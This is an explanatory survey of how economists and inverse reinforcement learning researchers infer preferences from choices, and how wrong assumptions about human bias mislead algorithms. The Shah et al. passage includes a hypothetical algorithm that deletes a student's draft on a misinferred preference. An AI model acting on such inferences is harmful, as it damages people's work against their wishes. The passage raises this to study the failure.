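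A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives an example of how much the inferred preferences depend on these assumptions. A man drinks coffee every morning, and a helper concludes that he would rather not but can't wake up without it, so the helper tries to wean him off it. The man has never taken heroin. If he tried it, he would soon behave like someone who wanted more, so another helper concludes that his abstinence is a mistake and offers him some. The man's behaviour fits both helpers' theories, but most people would find the first at least possible and the second absurd.

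*Normative assumptions*, another forum post, tries to explain what such judgements are based on. It suggests that calling behaviour irrational mostly means saying that it was influenced by something that should not matter. A woman who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch does not seem irrational, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. She would seem irrational if a random number made her want chocolate more.

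The post compares three situations in which a buyer's offer might change: the buyer hears a random number, the seller insults or compliments the buyer in private, or the seller does so in a public broadcast. It classes the effect of the random number as a bias, that of the public insult as perfectly rational, and that of the private insult as something in between. The offers could be identical in all three, but the situations differ in whether the buyer's feelings and reputation are at stake, and people generally think these are worth caring about.

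A comment on the post extends this to money pumps, a standard way of showing that someone is irrational. A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to a person but together leave her poorer and no better off in any other way. The trades prove she made a mistake only if she did not enjoy making them. Someone who watched a man buy cinema tickets every week, without knowing that he liked films, might think he was the victim of a money pump.

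People's agreement in their judgements shows that they share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. People with similar brains and upbringings could all misread the same behaviour in the same way. However, a machine built to serve people has no obvious alternative to starting from their ideas about what counts as wanting something.

Shah and colleagues suggest two simple assumptions that would rule out the opposite reward function. One is that the person is close to optimal at the tasks. The other is that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks, and so can work out how she plans and apply this to the rest. This second assumption brings in information from outside the behaviour, whereas Skalse and Abate describe Armstrong and Mindermann's result as being about learning the planner and the rewards together from a single stream of data.

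A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal statement of the result, proposed the weaker assumption that people learn. Suppose a toddler can choose between a cupcake and a cricket. At first he eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time he reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. Inferring that he prefers the cupcake again requires an assumption, that he got better at choosing, because a toddler who liked crickets and got worse at choosing would look the same. Leo, who enjoyed parties less than he thought, did get worse at judging how long to stay as he gained experience.

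Even if people learn to choose well, their choices may reveal only part of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a learner whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can learn which action such a learner prefers most in each situation, but not how it ranks the others. The observer can learn more by assuming Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely, because then even the rate of errors is informative. But the paper notes that a person would need to know the exact value of every action to behave this way.

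*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple device that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The device might like the first button and be forced to stop, like the second and be set free, or have its tastes changed by the switch. Other readers of the post rejected the search for a reward function, and one answered that the device has no values at all, any more than a retractable pen does. That seems right about the device, and it may be partly right about people, who perhaps have no single reward function for an observer to find. But it makes the observer's task harder, because the observer can no longer assume that there is a correct answer.

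Nobody yet knows how many normative assumptions a machine would need. Armstrong describes an optimistic possibility in which a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, would be enough. The machine would form its own idea of what a bias is, and could then learn far more from psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias. Without the examples, those texts would be just more human behaviour to explain. The machine could predict what people write about their wants and still have no reason to believe it.

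In Armstrong's pessimistic version, the examples do not generalise. Anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one knew it would happen. A machine that learned from labelled examples might therefore draw the line between biases and preferences in the wrong place. Its programmers could correct the mistakes they noticed, but it would still make mistakes in situations they had not labelled. Armstrong thinks greater intelligence would not help, because the difficulty would lie in the categories themselves, which even humans have trouble telling apart.

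## Evidence that can separate a mistake from a taste

An observer cannot infer people's preferences from their choices without assuming something about their mistakes. To tell whether a choice was a mistake, economists therefore collect other evidence, such as what the chooser expected or knew. They still need a normative assumption to interpret this evidence, but that assumption can be narrow and partly checkable.

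### Asking people what they will do

A payday loan is due on the borrower's next payday and typically costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, an annual rate of 391%. A woman who takes out one after another for months may have known from the start that she would need the money that long, or she may have expected each loan to be her last. Her forecasts would distinguish these two cases, though the lender's records would look the same in both.

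Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked 1,205 customers of a large lender in Indiana how likely they were to take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks. The average forecast was 70%, and according to a statewide loan database, 74% of a randomly chosen comparison group did borrow again. So borrowers anticipated most repeat borrowing. The researchers also told 103 economists, regulators and other experts that about 70% of borrowers would take out another loan, and asked them to guess the borrowers' average forecast. The experts' average guess was only 40%.

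About a quarter of the customers had taken out three or fewer loans from this lender in the previous six months, and they underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. Those who had borrowed more often were right on average, perhaps because they had learned from experience. But the researchers did not follow the same people over time, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

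A group's guesses can also be right on average when individual guesses are wrong. If half the group guesses 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, the average is exactly right. When the researchers asked customers about their past borrowing, 36% said they had borrowed more often than they had expected and 25% said less often.

A borrower who forecasts her borrowing correctly can still be present-biased, because a sophisticated borrower foresees her own lapses. To detect this, Allcott and colleagues adapted a method from Carrera and colleagues' study of gym members. Allcott's team described a $100 reward for taking out no payday loans for eight weeks, and asked customers what guaranteed payment they would accept instead. On average, customers thought the reward would cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%.

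The researchers could then calculate what the reward should be worth to a time-consistent borrower who doesn't mind risk. She has a 30% chance of collecting $100 without changing her behavior, which is worth $30. She has a 20% chance of giving up a loan to get the reward. Such a loan must be worth between $0 and $100 to her, or about $50 on average, so she gains about $50 by giving it up, which adds $10. The other half of the time she borrows and gets nothing. The reward is therefore worth $40 to her.

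Customers valued the reward for not borrowing at $52. The extra $12 suggests they wanted a reason not to borrow. Since they expected the reward to prevent a loan only 20% of the time, they were in effect willing to pay $60 for each loan it prevented. The true figure is probably higher, because the reward was uncertain and these customers disliked risk, valuing a coin flip for $100 at only $42. Allcott and colleagues estimate that customers had an average β of 0.74 to 0.83 and expected it to be 0.76 to 0.87, depending on how much they disliked risk.

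These estimates assume that customers reported their honest expectations. Customers predicted that the reward would cut borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it cut borrowing by only about 4. Allcott and colleagues attribute the error to the unfamiliar offer, which many customers may have forgotten. The error does not undermine the $40 figure, which depends on what customers expected to do. Exaggeration would not explain the extra $12 either, because if customers privately expected the reward to change nothing, it should have been worth only $30 to them. But Heidhues and colleagues think the customers had misread their own behaviour, as Leo did.

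As with the gym members, a wrong forecast does not show which mistake caused it. The inexperienced customers may have been naive about their present bias or too hopeful about their income.

The forecasts matter for policy because 18 American states effectively ban payday loans. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, even a slightly naive borrower can lose a lot. Allcott and colleagues instead assume that repaying is harder on some paydays than others. A borrower who slightly misjudges her present bias then acts differently than she expected only on the few paydays when repaying and borrowing again feel almost equally bad, so she loses little. They calculate that present bias could raise the least experienced customers' repayment costs by as much as 29%, but that customers who soon learned from experience would underestimate those costs by only about 7%.

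In the main simulations, borrowers get 89% to 96% as much benefit from payday loans as time-consistent borrowers would. A ban takes this benefit away, and lowering the maximum loan from $500 to $400 reduces it. Limiting how many times in a row people can borrow usually helps a little, because it makes them repay sooner, as they had wanted to.

These conclusions assume that borrowers make no other kind of mistake. A woman who doesn't know she could borrow more cheaply on a credit card may predict her payday loans perfectly and still pay far too much. The researchers also judge borrowers' welfare by their long-run preferences, as O'Donoghue and Rabin do.

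### Comparing shoppers with experts

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin for $1.99. Both had the same active ingredient and dose. Someone who bought Bayer may have found the familiar brand reassuring, or may have wrongly believed that it worked better. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at what pharmacists buy for themselves.

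"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" matched records of household purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of shoppers' occupations and knowledge. The average household chose a store brand for 74% of its headache remedy purchases, and pharmacists chose one for 91% of theirs. Suppose pharmacists know the facts and want the same things as everyone else. With a pharmacist's knowledge, the average household would then buy national brands 9% of the time instead of 26%, so about 17 of every 26 national-brand purchases are mistakes. This estimates the share of purchases that come from error, which Schwartz wants regulators to find out, but it does not identify the shoppers who made the mistakes.

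The estimate depends on pharmacists and other shoppers having the same tastes. Pharmacists differ from the average shopper in income and education, and may get free samples at work. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain in the same area and period. In these comparisons, pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely to choose a store brand. Occupation also had a sizeable effect among people who were no longer working.

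Other results suggest that knowledge explains the difference. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in every remedy were 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than those who could name none. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and believed store brands were just as safe, occupation and education made little difference. Knowledgeable shoppers did not buy more store-brand salt and sugar than other shoppers did, which suggests that they were not simply thriftier.

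The same method can suggest that people are paying for something they like. Chefs chose store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by an average of only 2%. Most people who pay extra for a national brand of food would apparently still do so if they knew what chefs know.

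Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs might affect how well a medicine works. If a woman's faith in Bayer helps it relieve her headaches, she gets a benefit for her extra $4.30 that a pharmacist would not get. She would then be right to buy Bayer even though she is wrong about the tablets, and correcting her belief could make her worse off.

Experts' choices are most useful as a guide when a product does much the same for everyone. Pharmacists' headaches are probably like anyone else's, so the painkillers they buy are a useful guide for other people. But a financial adviser's decision to turn down a variable-rate mortgage is weak evidence about whether Marta should, because his job and prospects differ from hers.

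### Testing what people know

Suppose Dana pays $60 to insure her $400 bicycle against theft for a year. Let p be her estimate of the probability of theft, and v be how bad the theft would be for her, in dollars. The insurance is worth p × v to her, so her purchase shows that p × v is at least 60.

If the true risk of theft is 10%, the insurance company pays out $40 a year on average. Dana may think that the risk is 15% and that losing the bicycle would be as bad as losing $400, which makes the insurance worth 0.15 × $400, or $60, to her. Or she may know the true risk but dislike sudden losses so much that losing the bicycle would feel like losing $600. The insurance is then worth 0.10 × $600, which is also $60.

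Her choices about this insurance cannot separate the two explanations. Even if the company found the highest price she would pay, it would learn only the product of p and v, because a higher p can offset a lower v, and vice versa. As with the customer who paid extra for a card without late fees, the purchase is a mistake only if she has overestimated the risk.

Asking Dana what she thinks the risk is would settle the matter, if she answers accurately. Economists with only insurance purchase records usually assume that customers know the risks and the terms, so they attribute any effects of confusion to risk aversion. Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, used a survey to measure the confusion separately.

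One study examined a large American firm whose employees could choose between two health plans. One plan covered almost all medical costs. The other was a high-deductible plan, which made employees pay their first medical bills themselves. A family that chose the high-deductible plan received $3,750 from the firm, then paid the first $3,750 of its medical costs and part of the rest, up to a total of $6,250. The family therefore gained $3,750 if nobody needed care and lost at most $2,500. Both plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments.

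Only 11% of employees chose the high-deductible plan in 2011. Handel and Kolstad calculate that about 60% would have saved money with it, assuming typical use of the plan's tax break. If employees understood both plans, only a strong dislike of risk could explain why so many turned this one down.

Handel and Kolstad illustrate employees' aversion to risk with a coin flip that pays $1,000 for heads and loses a certain amount for tails. Someone who didn't mind risk would accept any loss below $1,000. Judging by choices of plan alone, the average employee would accept a loss of no more than $367. But many employees may have stayed in the plan they already had out of habit, and allowing for this raises the figure to $812.

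Handel and Kolstad then sent a survey to 4,500 randomly chosen employees and got 1,661 responses. About 20% wrongly believed that the more generous plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% were not sure. When they included the survey answers in their model, the largest acceptable loss rose to $913. Most of the apparent dislike of risk therefore came from habit, confusion or a wish to avoid paperwork.

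This matters for policy. The firm dropped the generous plan in 2013, which exposed employees to more risk. Handel and Kolstad estimate that the added risk harmed employees by an average of $511 each when they attribute choices only to risk aversion, $148 when they also allow for habit, and $62 when they also include the survey answers.

The change could still be worthwhile if it discouraged people from using care of little value. In the model without the survey answers, the benefit outweighs the harm only if a 10% rise in what patients pay cuts their use of care by at least 2.8%. With the answers, a cut of 1.8% is enough, which is about what a well-known American experiment found. Both figures assume that the care people give up is worth nothing to them.

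The method assumes that confusion affected employees' choices, but an employee who hates risk has little reason to study the high-deductible plan, so her ignorance may result from her taste. Employees also answered the survey after choosing, and some may have given answers meant to justify their choice. Handel and Kolstad report several checks on these possibilities, but they did not randomly select some employees to receive information, which would have been a stronger test.

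Some answers are also hard to classify. Many employees thought the high-deductible plan would take more of their time, and the typical employee gave up $119 for each hour she expected to avoid. Whether this was a sensible choice or a mistake depends on whether the plan would really have taken those extra hours.

### Taking the risk out of a gamble

A survey can find only the mistakes that researchers think to ask about. Researchers can also recreate a choice without the thing the supposed taste is about. If people still behave the same way, the taste cannot be the reason, at least in the new version.

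*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) used this method to study gambles. People tend to value a 10% chance of winning $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average payout of $22.50. With losses the pattern reverses, so people tend to pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely loss and less than the average loss to avoid a likely one. They also tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described these patterns in prospect theory, and many economists treat them as preferences about risk.

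Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 10 that each held $25 and 90 that were empty. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the person received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 in this example. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values the example mirror at more than $2.50 is making a mistake.

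People made this mistake about as much as they overvalued the lottery. They also undervalued mirrors with 90 full boxes, and the people who made the largest errors with mirrors tended to value lotteries furthest from their average payout. Oprea concludes that these patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences.

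This conclusion rests on the assumption that people behave alike in the two versions for the same reason. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu challenged that assumption in 2025. Simonsohn writes on the blog Data Colada that 75% of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of each mirror was correct, while the median valuations of the lotteries fitted prospect theory.

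About 21% of participants also valued something at more than a plainly better alternative, such as a 10% chance of $25 at more than a 90% chance of it. Only about 3% did so in earlier studies. Confused answers can produce the same pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is too high for 10 full boxes and too low for 90. A person who does this with mirrors will probably do it with lotteries too, so confusion could also explain why the two sets of errors were related.

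Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that their result depended on using the median. Participants who got every comprehension question right still misvalued the mirrors, on average, in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of the wrong values were in that direction, and errors with mirrors still predicted behaviour with lotteries. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants made fewer errors as they went through them.

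Both sides can be right about the figures. Suppose 60 out of 100 people correctly value the mirror with 10 full boxes at $2.50, and the other 40 choose at random between $0 and $25. The median is $2.50, but the average is $6.50, and about 36 of the 40 random answers are too high. So the averages Oprea points to could come from careless answers alone. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% valued an option more highly than a plainly better one.

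The dispute is partly about what to call a careless answer. Oprea could reasonably say that people answer carelessly because the question is hard, which is a kind of complexity. Even so, the comparison with earlier studies suggests that ordinary gambles do not confuse people as much as these boxes did. Simonsohn also describes an experiment by Wu in which people chose between two options, such as $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25. They took more risks when a gain was unlikely than when it was likely, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Random answers cannot explain the result for gambles, because they would have split the choices evenly.

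Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested Oprea's method on two other patterns in experiments with more than 4,000 people. One is people's reluctance to take even small gambles. The other is the common ratio effect, in which people who prefer the safer of two gambles switch to the riskier one when the chances of winning each gamble shrink by the same proportion.

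The method at first implied that both patterns were mistakes, because people behaved similarly in tasks with and without risk. But some people had not realised that the riskless tasks involved no risk. When the researchers made this clearer, or counted only the tasks that people had understood, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks and stayed strong in the risky ones. This is good evidence against treating the patterns as mistakes just because they also appear without risk, but it does not show that people's choices about risk are correct.

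The experiments also showed that tests of knowledge like Handel and Kolstad's missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the riskless tasks, where the researchers knew the right answer. A person may understand all the facts about her options and still fail to work out which is best. Asking people how confident they were did not solve the problem. Some reported low confidence because they did not know whether a gamble would pay off, and others because they liked both options about equally.

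### Choices that change with the framing

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that should not affect what a person wants, such as which option she gets if she does nothing. Suppose a firm offers its employees a pension plan. Half of them, chosen at random, must sign up to join, and 40% do. The firm enrols the other half automatically but lets them leave, and 90% stay. Some employees must therefore be following the default, so their choices do not show whether they want the pension.

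In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to handle such cases. Roughly, an analyst may conclude that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. An employee who would join the pension only under automatic enrolment chooses it in one frame and refuses it in the other, so the analyst draws no conclusion about whether joining is better for her.

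The analyst can learn more from evidence that one frame leads people into error. Bernheim and colleagues describe the standard procedure as discarding the choices that show signs of error and inferring what people want from the rest. If employees fail to sign up because they keep putting off the form, the analyst can discard the choices made in the sign-up frame. She then relies on the choices made under automatic enrolment and concludes that 90% want the pension. If employees instead stay enrolled because they have not noticed the deductions from their pay, she relies on the sign-up frame and concludes that 40% want it.

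Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start with the people who choose the same option in every frame. If automatic enrolment at this firm never puts off anyone who would otherwise have signed up, 40% of employees join under either system, 10% join under neither, and 50% follow the default. Of the half who choose consistently, four-fifths want the pension. The firm can estimate these shares without seeing anyone choose twice, because it assigned employees to the two systems at random.

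The share of all employees who want the pension is harder to estimate. If the consistent employees all choose what they want, the share is between 40% and 90%, depending on what the other half want. It is 80% if those who follow the default have the same preferences as the consistent employees. But their preferences may differ, for instance if the people who most need a pension are also the most likely to sign up for one. Goldin and Reck develop tools for studying how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame, and illustrate them with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans.

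Goldin and Reck do not have to decide which frame is better, but they have to trust any choice that a person makes under both frames. They would therefore miss a mistake that people make under both. Colin would probably sign the same mortgage whichever loan the lender listed first, so he would count as a consistent chooser, like Marta.

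## What happens when a learning algorithm assumes the wrong bias

Economists who suspect that people are choosing badly can ask them what they expected or test what they know, but a learning algorithm often has only a record of what people did. Its programmers therefore have to assume how people's preferences affect their choices, and if the assumption is wrong, the algorithm can learn the wrong preferences.

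### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from behaviour. An IRL algorithm needs a set of candidate reward functions and a behavioural model, which gives the probability of each action if a given candidate is correct. For each candidate, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions. The simplest algorithms pick the candidate with the highest product. Bayesian ones start with a probability for each candidate, multiply it by that candidate's product, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

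The most common behavioural models assume that people act optimally or nearly so. Boltzmann rationality gives the probability of choosing action a as

P(a) = e^(αQ(a)) / Σ e^(αQ(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and chooses well afterwards. The number α measures how reliably she picks better actions. If α is 0, she picks at random, and as α grows, she comes closer to always picking the best. Many papers call this number β, but it has nothing to do with present bias. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that economists and psychologists use the same formula under the name of the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

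With two options, the choice probabilities depend on Q only through the difference Q(A) − Q(B). The odds of choosing A over B are e^(α(Q(A) − Q(B))). If α is 1 and Q(A) is 1.39 higher than Q(B), the odds are about 4 to 1, so the person picks A about 80% of the time.

### A mistake that more data makes worse

Suppose Felix prefers cooking dinner to ordering a takeaway by a margin of 1.39. But he decides when he is tired and hungry, and present bias leads him to order a takeaway on 80% of evenings. An algorithm observes his choices and assumes that he is Boltzmann-rational with an α of 1. It initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that cooking is better by 1.39 and that the takeaway is better by 1.39.

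Each takeaway multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong candidate by 4, and each home-cooked meal divides them by 4. After five evenings with four takeaways, the odds are 64 to 1 for the wrong candidate. After ten evenings with eight takeaways, they are 4,096 to 1, and after 20 evenings at the same rate they are about 17 million to 1. If the algorithm could consider any margin, it would estimate that the takeaway is better by 1.39, which has the wrong sign. The standard error would fall from 0.25 after 100 evenings to 0.025 after 10,000, but the sign would still be wrong.

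Checking the algorithm's predictions would not reveal that it assumes the wrong bias, because it correctly predicts that Felix will order takeaway on 80% of evenings. An algorithm that correctly assumed he picks the worse option 80% of the time would make the same prediction, but after ten evenings it would conclude, with odds of 4,096 to 1, that he prefers to cook.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

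Programmers can try to avoid this by having the algorithm infer a person's biases along with her preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for imaginary people who walk to a restaurant in a gridworld, a map made of squares. Two of them, Alice and Beth, would be better off eating at a vegetarian café, but the short route there passes a doughnut shop. Alice takes the short route and ends up in the doughnut shop, while Beth takes a longer route that avoids it.

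Both discount hyperbolically, which is similar to present bias. A reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is four steps away by the short route and five by the long one.

At the start, the doughnut feels like 6/4, or 1.5, and the café feels like 10/5, or 2, so Alice sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut feels like 6 and the café, one step further on, feels like only 5, so she goes in. Alice is naive and did not expect to change her mind. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would do the same, so for her the short route leads to a doughnut that feels like 1.5. She takes the long route because the café feels like 10/6, or about 1.67, that way.

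If k were fixed at 1 and the value of a doughnut at 6, the algorithm could infer from Alice's route that she values the café at between 7.5 and 12. Below 7.5 she would never have set off for it, and above 12 she would have resisted the doughnut. Beth's detour implies a value between 9 and 12, because below 9 the detour would not be worth the trouble, and above 12 she could walk past the doughnut shop without giving in.

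In practice, the algorithm is not given these values, so it assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, strength of discounting, type (naive, sophisticated or time-consistent) and randomness. From Alice's route, it inferred that either she is naive and likes the café somewhat more, or she acts very randomly. Allowing for false beliefs added further explanations. For example, someone who takes Beth's route may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed.

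Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. One group of 120 knew that the walker was well informed and had seen her choose the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People without this background more often mentioned tastes or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The algorithm also gave more weight to tastes and false beliefs, since temptation explains the routes only if the values fall in a narrow range.

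In a third experiment, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's detour. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and a narrow majority of people, 27 of 50 (54%), also thought she did. An algorithm that ignored time inconsistency concluded that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error. The two percentages are hard to compare, because the first measures the algorithm's confidence and the second is the share of people who chose the café. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

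The method also depends on the programmers having listed the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

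### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases by training a neural network to imitate the planner. They simulated 12 kinds of decision-maker in small mazes, including naive, sophisticated and overconfident ones, half of them with Boltzmann noise. In one version of the method, they trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version, they gave it no rewards. They first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

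They judged each method by how much of the maximum true reward a machine would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

| What the algorithm assumes or learns | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
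| Learns the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The result in the last row is expected, given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from its rewards. Starting the method near optimal behaviour was enough to make it work, at least for these decision-makers, most of whom performed fairly well.

But the neural network was a source of error. With optimal decision-makers, an exact planning program used in its place collected 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the two learning methods that worked. The program assumed nearly optimal behaviour, yet it also collected over 96% with naive and sophisticated decision-makers whose choices had no noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work in these mazes because even biased decision-makers usually reach the best square eventually, and identifying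 that square is most of the task. With some of the noisy decision-makers, though, the program collected less than 10%. The learning methods were more dependable but often less accurate, and Shah and colleagues recommend combining them with what researchers already know about human biases.

### When a known bias helps

A bias can even make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function.

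In one simulation, a driver had to merge into a lane, and an observer tried to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead pulled in between two cars whatever their reward function, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% for three-step drivers, but only about 25%, no better than guessing, for seven-step drivers.

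Chan and colleagues also simulated people in small, randomly generated worlds. They tried several biases at various strengths, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. Every bias except one based on prospect theory had some strength at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

But when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the results could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses. The algorithm that watched Felix also ended up worse off than when it started, going from even odds to near certainty about the wrong answer. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming a similar bias helped too, even when the observer confused planning only a few steps ahead with discounting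 the future steeply. These results suggest that a rough model of the right bias is useful, though real people combine many biases and Chan and colleagues mostly simulated one at a time.

### How wrong a behavioural model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors in a behavioural model are harmless if the algorithm has unlimited data. The answer depends on whether the algorithm has to rank all policies correctly or only identify the best ones.

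| Model the algorithm assumes | Harmless errors when it looks for the best policies | Harmless errors when it ranks all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person is always most likely to choose the best action | A wrong value of α |

Felix fails the test for Boltzmann rationality because he usually picks the worse option. If he cooked on 51% of evenings, he would pass, whatever caused the other 49%. If a woman chooses her favourite of three meals 50% of the time, her second choice 20% of the time and her least favourite 30% of the time, the algorithm identifies her favourite but reverses the order of the other two. A wrong α is harmless because it changes the scale of the inferred preferences but not their order. If the algorithm assumes that α is 1 when it is really 2,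 it will overestimate every difference between options by a factor of two.

None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the algorithm is wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards (the discount rate) or about how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small error of this kind is not guaranteed to lead to only a small error in the reward function, as they had presumed it would in 2022. However small the error in the discount rate, the algorithm may infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

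This can happen because credits and debits added to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged only at the discount rate where they cancel out. Suppose the algorithm assumes that each step's rewards count for 0.91 as much as the previous step's. It could add a credit of 910 for entering a room and a debit of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At that rate, the debit counts for 910 on entry, so the two cancel. If the person's true rate is 0.90, the debit counts for only 900, which leaves a false reward of 10 for entering the room that could outweigh everything she cares about.

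An algorithm that favoured small rewards would avoid credits this large. Skalse and Abate agree that programmers might avoid the problem by restricting the candidate reward functions, but point out that the programmers would have to be sure not to exclude the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also began with a worst case. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the algorithm gets badly wrong. They constructed this person by making her differ from the model only at the exact actions in the record, such as one particular steering angle but not the angles on either side. Real people are unlikely to behave like this.

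They then proved that under a further assumption the error has a limit:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̂ for the algorithm's estimate of them. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the person's actual behaviour differs from the model's predictions, and c is a constant from the assumption. Halving D halves the limit. The assumption, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this assumption fails. But in their experiments, which used gridworlds, a video game about landing a spacecraft and some data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

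Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be numerically close and still imply opposite preferences. If cooking is worth 0.01 and a takeaway −0.01, reversing the signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses the choice. This matters less if the size of a reward shows how much a person cares, because someone whose options differ by 0.02 loses little by getting the wrong one. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. In any case, the limit doesn't help much with Felix, because D is large. The model predicts that a man who prefers cooking by 1.39 will cook on 80% of evenings, but Felix cooks on 20%.

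### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

An observer can also learn more from decisions made under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If tests always showed who was having one, every doctor would treat those patients and nobody else, so their decisions would not show whether they thought it worse to miss a heart attack or to treat someone unnecessarily.

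When the diagnosis is uncertain, an observer can infer from the doctor's decisions how she weighs the two possible errors. Let c be the weight she gives to treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, and 1 − c the weight she gives to missing a heart attack. She should treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she treats patients with a probability of 21% but not those with 19%, then c is about 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The number of decisions the observer needs to find c to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, and is smaller when more patients are near her threshold.

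The method works even for some doctors who make mistakes. Suppose a doctor ignores part of each patient's record but makes the best decisions she can with the rest. An observer who knows what she ignores can still find c exactly, given enough decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that he can do so even without knowing what she ignores, as long as the possible decision rules satisfy a smoothness condition.

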